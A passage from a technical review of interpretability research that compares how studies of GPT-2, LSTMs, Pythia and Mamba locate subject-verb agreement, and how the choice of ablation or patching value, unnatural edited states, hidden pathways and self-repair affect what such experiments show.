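The models were five sizes of GPT-2, plus Transformer-XL and XLNet. The input change was to switch the subject between singular and plural. If y is the wrong verb's probability divided by the right verb's, switching the subject makes the wrong verb right and turns the ratio into 1/y for the other sentence. The total effect for a pair of sentences is therefore

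total effect = 1 / (y(singular) · y(plural)) − 1.

A model that favours the right verb by 50 to 1 in both sentences has y = 0.02 for each and a total effect of 2,499. When the verb came straight after its subject, average total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above those for gender bias. This is unsurprising, since training rewards correct agreement. The natural logarithm of 1 plus the total effect is the sum of the two sentences' logit differences, so these large averages correspond to a logit difference of at most about 3.5 to 4.3 per sentence.

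Larger models did not have larger total effects. Adverbs between subject and verb raised the effect, while phrases containing another noun lowered it. Distance alone cannot explain the difference, because "openly and deliberately" puts as many words between subject and verb as "behind the cars" does. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which raises the probability of both verb forms, but more so for the correct one.

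GPT-2 also had a larger margin for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure, whereas the Italian LSTMs had defaulted to the singular. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that English differs because its present-tense verbs take an ending in the singular, as in "greets", but not in the plural.

### Two mechanisms or two positions?

Finlayson and colleagues then measured the natural indirect effect of each neuron by giving it the value it would have had with the other subject, and averaged the top 5% of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2, when the verb directly followed its subject, the effects grew all the way to the top layer. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. They concluded that these models have separate mechanisms for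 adjacent and non-adjacent agreement, and compared this with the short-range and long-range units in the LSTM.

The grid suggests a simpler explanation for part of the contrast. Finlayson and colleagues do not state at which position they set the neurons, but they follow Vig and colleagues, who edited the word they had changed, which here is the subject. A top-layer edit at the subject can affect the logits only if the subject is the last word of the prompt. In "The kids gently", the model predicts the verb from the position of "gently", and no later layer uses the top-layer vector at "kids", so editing that vector has no effect, whatever mechanism the model uses. A single adverb is therefore enough to produce the second pattern, since it moves the prediction to another position.

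The same reasoning fits XLNet, whose effects fell towards zero in the last layer for all six structures. XLNet predicts a missing word from a separate position reserved for that word, so the subject never occupies the position that feeds the logits. Finlayson and colleagues suggest instead that XLNet has one mechanism because it trains on many word orders.

A later circuit also casts doubt on a strict division. Yao and colleagues found a small set of components in Pythia-1b using only sentences with a prepositional phrase. Replacing these components' activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb in the original sentences and 67% in sentences without a distractor. In this model at least, much of the same machinery handles both kinds of sentence. The circuit failed when they appended an adverb to the sentences, so it is not completely general.

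The LSTM comparison is also loose because the LSTM's short-range units lost the subject's number when another noun appeared, whereas the patterns in GPT-2 differ depending on whether any word at all follows the subject.

Finlayson and colleagues also asked whether different structures rely on the same neurons. For every pair of structures, they measured how much the top 5% of neurons in each layer overlapped, then compared the overlaps with the similarities they expected from features such as the presence of a relative clause or an attractor. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlaps matched the expected similarities best at layer 21 of 24. This is suggestive, but they picked the best-matching layer for each model and had adjusted the weight of one feature to make the expected similarities more plausible. XLNet had less overlap between structures than the other models, which is hard to reconcile with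 the idea that it uses a single mechanism.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

The results for attention heads were uninformative. In GPT-2 Small, switching the subject's number produced positive and negative indirect effects that summed to nearly zero for most structures. Finlayson and colleagues thought these effects might simply be noise. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results and always implicated head 0.10. That head attends to the second word of the prompt, which in these templates is always the first noun.

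In a transformer, only attention can carry the subject's number to a later position, so some heads must matter whenever other words separate the subject from the verb. If Finlayson and colleagues replaced only attention weights, as Vig and colleagues had, they could easily have missed these heads, which could explain the null result. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.8 whether it is "boy" or "boys". Its output is 0.8 times a vector derived from the subject, plus smaller terms. Copying the weights from the "boys" sentence into the "boy" sentence changes nothing, but copying the output transfers the subject's number.

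Researchers who later replaced whole outputs found clear effects. Yao and colleagues identified one dominant attention head, 13.7, in Pythia-1b. Replacing its output with an average removed 67% of the preference for the correct verb, and replacing it with the output from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 68% of the way to that sentence's value. Almost all of this effect passed through a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional value output.

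In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched head outputs in five model families and 29 languages. They prompted the models explicitly for a verb form, with text such as "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense" followed by a pronoun. Within each model, they correlated the maps of important heads between languages. Languages that mark person and number on the verb had similar maps, and English resembled them most in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. The correlations don't distinguish heads that help produce the right form from heads that hinder it, so they show only that languages share important locations. The shared heads also attended to similar parts of the prompt.

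### How few components does agreement need?

Comparing the LSTM's two number units, 776 and 988, with Finlayson and colleagues' top 5% of neurons does not show that transformers spread agreement more widely. The 5% was a fixed share, about 38 neurons per layer in GPT-2 Small, and would have been the same size if only one neuron had mattered. Finlayson and colleagues also edited neurons one at a time and did not test how many together were enough to produce agreement.

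The edits also differ. An LSTM unit is the same coordinate at every word, and Lakretz and colleagues held it at zero for the whole sentence and measured accuracy. A GPT-2 neuron belongs to one layer and has a separate value at each position. Finlayson and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with one from another sentence and measured the probability ratio.

The circuit in Pythia-1b is a closer counterpart to the number units. Yao and colleagues searched for a small group of components and then tested them together. Their final circuit has ten neurons at the subject, attention head 13.7, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. The ten subject neurons are very active for plural nouns, but about as active for singular nouns as for words that are not nouns. This pattern resembles that of the LSTM's plural unit, 776.

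| Study | Network | What they edited | New value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakretz and colleagues | LSTM | unit 776 of 1,300 | zero | accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% ("the boys near the car") |
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1b | 18 neurons and one head | average | logit difference from 3.48 to 0.76 |
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1b | 18 neurons and one head | from the other subject | logit difference from 3.48 to −2.29 |

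The last two rows show the difference between losing the grammatical number and receiving the opposite one. With average values, the model still favours the right verb, typically by about 2 to 1, but with values from the other sentence it favours the wrong verb by about 10 to 1.

Editing the head and every neuron in the same layers and positions had only slightly stronger effects, although that involves about 6,000 times as many neurons. The circuit also worked on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, where averaging it removed 73% of the preference. Yao and colleagues chose some neurons by hand and do not present the circuit as complete. A second head (15.2) and neurons at the preposition also carry some information about number. The result shows that transformers can have sparse agreement circuits, but not that such circuits are typical.

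Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for grammar units in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1% of residual stream coordinates (768 in GPT-2 XL) whose activation magnitudes best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Zeroing these coordinates lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random sets. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's 7B model to 20.91 in Gemma.

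Different tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40.29% of their units on average. Different types of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, shared 15% to 23%, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6% to 8%. A control by Kryvosheieva and colleagues reduces this contrast. They replaced nouns or verbs with others that changed the meaning but kept the grammar intact, and the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%.

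These units also differ in kind from the LSTM's number units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them by their activations at the last token of a complete sentence, after the right or wrong verb had appeared. A unit selected this way may respond to the error without helping to hold the subject's number before the verb. The ablations show that the selected units affect the model's judgements, but the selection method is closer to probing than to measuring an indirect effect.

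### Mamba has a state and a residual stream

Recent recurrent language models combine the two architectures' structures. A Mamba model has a residual stream that passes up through its layers, like a transformer's, and each layer also carries a recurrent state from word to word. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, summarise one layer as

sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

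yₜ = Cₜ sₜ + Dₜ xₜ,

where xₜ is the layer's input at word t, sₜ is its state, and yₜ leads to the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. The state runs sideways through the sentence and the stream runs upwards at each word. An edit to the stream can influence later words only by changing the states of the layers above it. An edit to a layer's state influences later words through that same layer. Replacing the whole remembered past would require changing the state of every layer, along with the few recent inputs that Mamba's short convolution also uses.

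Jiang fine-tuned the 24-layer Mamba-130M on the parity and bracket-depth tasks, then patched its residual stream at the answer position after layer 22, counting from 0. One layer remained after the patch, and its recurrent state still came from the corrupted sequence. The patch recovered 97.5% of the gap in the right answer's logit between the corrupted and clean runs on parity, and 98.4% on bracket depth.

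This shows that the stream at that position already contains nearly everything needed to produce the answer. The patch did not change any of the recurrent states up to that point, so it does not show where the model kept the running parity while it read the sequence. In an LSTM, the nearest equivalent would be to replace the top hidden state just before the network computes its logits. After layer 23, the patch recovers 100% by construction, since only a normalisation and the output weights follow.

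Jiang also describes an easy mistake to make with Mamba, whose code returns a layer's own output and the stream accumulated before that layer as two separate tensors (arrays of numbers). A researcher who saves only the second has the stream from one layer earlier. The distance between the two versions was 31% of the true stream's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. If a researcher trained a probe on one version and edited the other, no error message would appear, but the two results would concern different quantities.

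In one example from Wang and Reid, information is easier to find in the state than in the residual stream. The prompt is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", and the unstated intermediate step is Seattle. They decoded words from the state and the residual stream in Mamba-2, using average derivatives of the model's later activations. At layer 28, Seattle ranked first in the state from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it was outside the top 100 at every layer throughout the words "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last word. A researcher who examined only the stream at "border" could conclude that the model no longer represented Seattle. The reverse happened with another prompt, where the intermediate word became readable only in the stream.

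They then edited the stream, the state or both. These edits are not patches from a second run. For two words, such as "Canada" and "Brazil", they took directions a and b of length 1 in the activations and applied

x′ = x + (x · a)(b − a)

at every position of the prompt, usually throughout the middle half of the layers. If x · a is negative, this edit moves the activations away from Brazil. Their guarded version replaces x · a with its absolute value, so it always pushes towards the new word.

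In the naming task, the model is prompted to name something, such as a country, and an edit succeeds if the new word enters the model's top five. In the two-step task, the researchers edit the unstated intermediate, and the model has to give the answer that follows from the new one. If they change Brazil to Mexico, for example, the model should give Spanish as the language. Each cell gives the number of successes for the simple edit, then for the guarded one.

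| Model and task | Trials | Stream only | State only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, naming | 446 | 446 / 417 | 32 / 290 | 446 / 426 |
| Mamba-2, naming | 335 | 44 / 291 | 0 / 258 | 47 / 333 |
| Mamba-3, naming | 728 | 700 / 713 | 115 / 662 | 703 / 677 |
| Mamba-1, two steps | 90 | 10 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 11 / 4 |
| Mamba-2, two steps | 90 | 1 / 12 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 6 |
| Mamba-3, two steps | 90 | 3 / 0 | 12 / 16 | 14 / 0 |

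With the simple edit, Mamba-2's state seemed to have no influence on naming. The guarded edit to the same state succeeded in 258 of 335 trials, while random directions of the same size never succeeded. The simple edit therefore failed because of how it changed the state, not because the output was independent of the state. The two kinds of edit changed the activations by different amounts, so the comparison doesn't show that guarded edits work better at equal strength.

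The two-step task is harder to interpret because success was rare and the unedited models already met the criterion in one trial of 90. The comparison for Mamba-1 is also uneven, since Wang and Reid edited the stream in 33 layers but the state in only 12. But for Mamba-3, the choice of tensor mattered. The guarded edit gave the requested answer 16 times when applied to the state, and never when applied to the stream or to both. If Wang and Reid had tested only the stream and the joint edit, they would have missed that editing Mamba-3's state can redirect the answer. Guarded edits often made a model output the new intermediate, such as "Mexico" instead of "Spanish".

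## Whether an edited state still behaves like a natural one

Wang and Reid's simple edit to Mamba-2's state always failed in the naming task, but their guarded edit to the same state usually succeeded. An intervention's result can therefore depend on the value researchers write into a component, as well as on the component itself. To treat the result as evidence about the unedited network, researchers have to assume that later layers compute from the edited state much as they would from a natural one. Zeroing an LSTM unit and copying an activation between runs both require this assumption.

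### Six replacement values for one unit

Suppose a unit has the value u = 2 after a singular subject and u = 6 after a plural one, and both kinds of sentence are equally common. The rest of the network converts u into the plural verb's logit minus the singular verb's:

logit difference = min(u − 3, 1).

The difference rises with u until it reaches 1 at u = 4, then stays there. The last column of the table gives the unit's importance, measured as the average squared change in the logit difference.

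| Replacement | Logit difference, singular subject | Logit difference, plural subject | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | −3 | −3 | 10 |
| Average over sentences (4) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise (add 4 or −4 at random) | 1 or −5 | 1 or −1 | 6 |
| Value from a random sentence | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | 2 |
| Value from the same sentence with the other number | 1 | −1 | 4 |
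| Best constant (3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unit is the same in every row, but its measured importance ranges from 1 to 10. Zero is below both natural values and makes the network favor the singular more strongly than any real sentence does. The average is not neutral, because it has the same effect as a plural subject. It gets the same score as the value from a random sentence only because it spoils the answer for every singular sentence and no plural ones, while the random value spoils it for half of each. The matched sentence supplies the opposite grammatical number, so that row measures how much the answer changes with the unit's value rather than how well the network does without the unit.

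The last row is an example of optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define as replacing a component with the constant

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ],

where M(x) is the model's ordinary output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss that compares them. They distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network responds as if it had read a different input, or receives a mixture of signals that it never met in training.

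Any replacement chosen without regard to the input deletes everything the component carried about that input. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute all loss above that minimum to spoofing. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, was 11.1% of its loss under zeroing, 17.7% of that under random resampling and 33.0% of that under averaging. By this reasoning, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the loss even with averages, which Wang and colleagues had preferred to zeros.

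Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from replacement with matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing. But a low loss does not make the edited state natural. In the example above, the best constant is 3, a value the unit never takes.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the experiment. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, replacing the activations of language-related neurons with those from an alternative input lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points, while replacing them with averages lowered it by 6.2. Both edits left other tasks almost unharmed, so the choice affected the measured size of the neurons' effect more than the evidence that they are specialised. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that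 zeros, averages and resampled values gave similar results when a few important components were removed; the share of changed predictions differed by at most seven points. The choice mattered much more when the experiment kept a few components and replaced everything else.

Agreement between two replacement values also tells us little when the values are nearly the same. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their ablations of grammar units with an average instead of zero, and in five of seven models the accuracy drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 or more. In those models the average was almost zero, so the two edits were nearly identical. In GPT-2, where averages often differed clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

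### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

A value copied from a real run is one the component can take, but it may never occur together with the other values in the base run. For example, copying only the LSTM's plural unit from "the boys near the car" into "the boy near the car" would make the singular and plural units active at once, although each value is natural on its own.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove geometrically that combining coordinates from two natural states can produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the disc.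 Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every such combination of its points' coordinates.

They also construct a case where such a patch gives the expected answer by the wrong route. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. If a researcher copies only h₂, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y becomes −1, exactly the source's output. The result suggests that h₂ carries the answer, although in ordinary runs h₁ cancels its effect. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

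### A patch through a dormant pathway

A network may spread a property over many units, so researchers also patch along directions. For a direction v of length 1, they replace the base activation h with

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v.

Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. It uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces the outputs a proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this search can succeed with a direction the network does not use.

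Their construction combines two perpendicular directions of length 1. The disconnected direction d differs between the two prompts but has no influence on later layers. The dormant direction q could influence the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either one alone does nothing. Now let v = (d + q)/√2, and let D be the difference between the source and base activations along d. Since there is no difference along q, the patch adds

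(D/√2) · (d + q)/√2 = ½D(d + q).

The part along d does not affect the later layers, but the new part along q does, so the edit has turned a difference that had no effect into one that has an effect.

In their toy network, an input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network therefore copies its input to its output through h₃. The table shows patches from a source run with input 5 into a base run with input 1.

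| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, unedited | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, unedited | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last two rows give the same output, but in the last row the signal passes through h₂, which is zero in every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find directions that encode which of the two names comes first, and patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. One direction was in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to be important. This MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. The other direction was in the residual stream after that layer, where they counted a direction as disconnected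 if it did not affect the name movers' queries. The table shows the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value.

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Entire activation | −8 | 123.6 |

Copying the entire MLP activation also copies everything along the chosen direction, yet it slightly strengthened the original answer. The effect of the MLP direction therefore depends on leaving the rest of the MLP at its base values. The residual stream direction works with or without its disconnected part, and copying the whole residual stream vector works too.

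The same construction may explain why ROME can insert a false fact at layers where tracing does not locate the original fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with edits along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001.

### The reply from DAS's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the obviously relevant direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

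This counterexample works only if the vector isn't rescaled. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along a direction, which requires a vector of length 1. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the hidden states of the two runs differ by (4, 0, 4). The patch then changes the output by (4/√5) × √5 = 4 and gives 5 again. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but this calculation gives no discrepancy. But the misleading direction also passes, because what remains of it points the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this toy network, and the results in GPT-2 matter more.

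Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half with almost no change in behaviour, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component's contribution can still be substantial, since several components jointly determine the answer.

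The reply also rejects the word "illusion". Natural states vary along both connected and disconnected directions, so a useful direction will generally contain some of each. This is a good reason not to treat every disconnected part as a warning, but the MLP result still isn't evidence that the unedited model uses this direction, because copying the whole MLP activation had the opposite effect.

### Measuring how far a state has moved

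Grant and colleagues examined how often interventions produce unnatural states in language models based on Llama. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and patching with DAS. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features.)

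Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, the least average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. With all three methods, edited states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. Other measures test for individual outliers, such as the distance from an edited state to a flat surface fitted to its nearest natural states.

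An edit can move a state far from natural ones without doing harm. If the next weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and adding v has no effect on later layers. If later layers depend only on whether a value is positive or negative, changing its size but not its sign also leaves the output unchanged. The harm depends on what the researcher claims, though, because such an edit could still mislead someone making a claim about the individual multiplications inside W.

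Grant and colleagues also give a harmful case with two classes, A and B, where one hidden unit outputs

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit outputs zero for all four. Adding the mean of A minus the mean of B to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network then predicts A only because of this unit, which never contributes when the network predicts A from a natural state.

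To reduce the risk, they added a term to DAS's training objective that pulls each edited state towards natural states with the intended properties. A small weight on this term reduced the distance between edited and natural states without lowering accuracy. They caution that a shorter distance does not guarantee that the edit avoids hidden pathways.

Researchers have since begun checking how far their edits move a state from natural ones. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that their edits to Gemma 3 27B caused shifts within the natural variation between trials, and took this as evidence against generic disruption. Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026) includes software that flags distant states and labels them harmful if the edit has a large effect on the output. An edit that acts through a genuine mechanism can also have a large effect, so the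 label does not show how the edit produced its effect.

### Pathways planted in four models

Researchers normally can't check these measures, because they do not know which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting pathways of their own in four models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and two sizes of Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each added unit computes

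max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b exceeds the largest value of u · x on any test prompt. The pathways are therefore silent in ordinary runs, but an edit can activate them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on agreement and gendered pronouns. They labelled a success as using the wrong mechanism if the answer changed back when they switched the pathways off.

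They then tested whether the distance between an edited state and its nearest natural neighbour could identify these cases. On the gender task, the AUC was worse than chance, between 0.21 and 0.46, for every model and type of pathway. Edited states that succeeded through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than those that succeeded genuinely. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while genuine successes often require a larger edit.

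Their own test looks further along the network. It reruns the edited model while forcing every later MLP neuron at the last position to stay within its range in natural runs that give the same answer. The score, called the hidden-pathway contribution, is the lost part of the logit difference divided by a typical natural one:

HPC = max(0, s · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD_natural|,

where LD is the logit difference after the edit and s is its sign. If the edit gives a difference of 3, clamping lowers it to 0.5, and the typical natural difference is 2, the score is 1.25.

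The table gives AUCs for the agreement task. In the spread-out pathways, 64 neurons can leave their natural ranges. In the in-range pathways, each of 128 neurons stays within its natural range, and only their combination is unnatural. The last column gives AUCs for a version of the test that first moves later activations towards nearby natural ones.

| Model | Spread-out: distance | Spread-out: clamping | In-range: distance | In-range: clamping | In-range: adjusted test |
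|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for spread-out pathways mainly show that the test works, because clamping targets this kind of activity. In-range pathways are harder to detect, and on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, neither version detected them better than chance.

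Searching for a direction made the problem worse. When the models contained pathways that push neurons out of range, those pathways produced more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task. On the agreement task, this was true of at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 Small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2 Small, penalising unnatural later activity lowered the share of such successes on the gender task from nearly all to under 5%, but it also somewhat reduced the total number of successes.

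Liu and Chen also tested the original models, without planted pathways. They counted successes with a score above 1, which means that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural logit difference. For standard interventions, the rate was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and zero when they copied the whole residual stream vector at one position.

The exception was restricted DAS, which has to avoid the direction that ordinary DAS finds and the directions in which natural states vary most. On agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes scored above 1 when it had to avoid one of those high-variation directions, and 47 of 155 did when it had to avoid four. All of these were at the last token. In Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1 when it had to avoid one such direction.

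The figure of about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B covers only possible wrong-mechanism successes, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model and later layers may compensate for the clamping. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that push neurons outside their natural ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught at least 80% of wrong-mechanism successes through such out-of-range pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways.

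### The most and least exposed experiments

This doubt is strongest for edits that researchers optimised to produce a particular answer, because the optimisation can use any method that produces it, including one the network would not normally use. ROME, for example, optimises an MLP output to make a false answer likely. The doubt is weaker for the gradient edit of LSTM states, because the direction of that edit came from a probe for grammatical number. However, its perplexity check measured only the predicted words, so it could not show whether the network reached the right verb in an unusual way.

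Causal tracing restores a natural state, but the noise around it is unnatural, so a strong recovery may partly depend on how the model handles damaged input. Large deletions can also produce unnatural states, as happened when Elazar and colleagues removed nearly all of BERT's directions. The test of the indirect-object circuit set 118 heads to their average outputs at once, a combination that may not occur on any prompt. Path patching departs further from natural states by design, because it gives two downstream components different values for the same component's output.

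Edits are safest when they replace everything the later computation depends on, such as an LSTM's complete state. Copying one residual stream vector in a transformer is less safe because the other positions keep their base values, but the mismatch is small when the prompts are closely matched. Zeroing LSTM unit 776 or 988 is in between, since zero is probably close to a natural value for either unit alone but not for both at once. The problem does not affect Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fail on the inner verb of nested clauses, because those errors occurred in unedited networks.

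## Testing one component at a time on chosen sentences

When Lakretz and colleagues zeroed the 1,300 units of their LSTM one at a time, they missed ten short-range number units that mattered only as a group. Most researchers who moved on to transformers also edited one neuron or head at a time, treated the architecture's own components as the things to test, and scored the model's choice between two answers on sentences written for the test. Each of these practices rests on an assumption that later experiments have tested.

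### Components that compensate

The effect of editing one component measures its importance only if the rest of the network does not compensate. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads took over from the edited name movers, and Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training was the cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

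The study measured each layer's effect in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top word. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with one from another prompt and all later layers recompute. Across 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. It should usually be larger, because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

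Later layers had compensated for the change, an effect researchers call self-repair. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top word's logit lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text, which for Pythia-1B meant a million tokens of its training data. They define

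self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the part of the loss that the rest of the model made up. Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

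Some self-repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the edit, and no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

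If the logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the two terms are +0.20 and −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may cause about 30% of self-repair.

The rescaling also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the replacement came from other text, 99% when it was an average and 100% when it was zero. Part of what looks like a property of the network therefore comes from the choice of ablation.

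### Backups and counterweights

Researchers disagree about what the compensating components do before the ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as dormant backups. They removed the three name movers from GPT-2 Small and ranked the remaining heads by how much this increased the effect of ablating each one. The ranking separated the eight known backup heads from the others with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score calculated from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that the damage was similar, the AUC averaged 0.40, so the response is specific to the name movers.

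Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components are active all along. They studied how four models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, judge statements true or false. In each model, they moved one or two important neurons by degrees from their ordinary values towards their values for the opposite statement. At each step they measured how much another component supported the right verdict. They found

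contribution = a + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the ordinary value, 0 for the midpoint between the two statements and −1 for the opposite value. A backup that switches on would contribute nothing new until λ fell below some threshold.

Of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. If a is 0.5 and γ is −1, for example, the component contributes −0.5 in the ordinary run and +0.5 when λ is 0. An ablation that sets λ to 0 would make it look as if a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule throughout. They call these components counterweights.

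For this task, they selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth. The lines predicted new values between the fitted points well, but another smooth curve might have done so too. They also tested the rule on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. Of the ten heads that their edit could affect, seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Each account fits some heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used patching to remeasure the backup heads of GPT-2 Small. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect with or without the name movers. Head 10.2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, as expected of a backup. Head 11.2's effect on the right answer changed from -0.36 to +0.24, which looks more like the behavior of a counterweight.

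*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another, the backup response grew and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so.

Because other components can compensate for an ablated one, a small effect after a single ablation is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, though a large effect is still good evidence that the output depends on it. McGrath and colleagues note that this compensation is usually incomplete, so ablations still give some information about a component's importance.

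### Interactions that grow with distance

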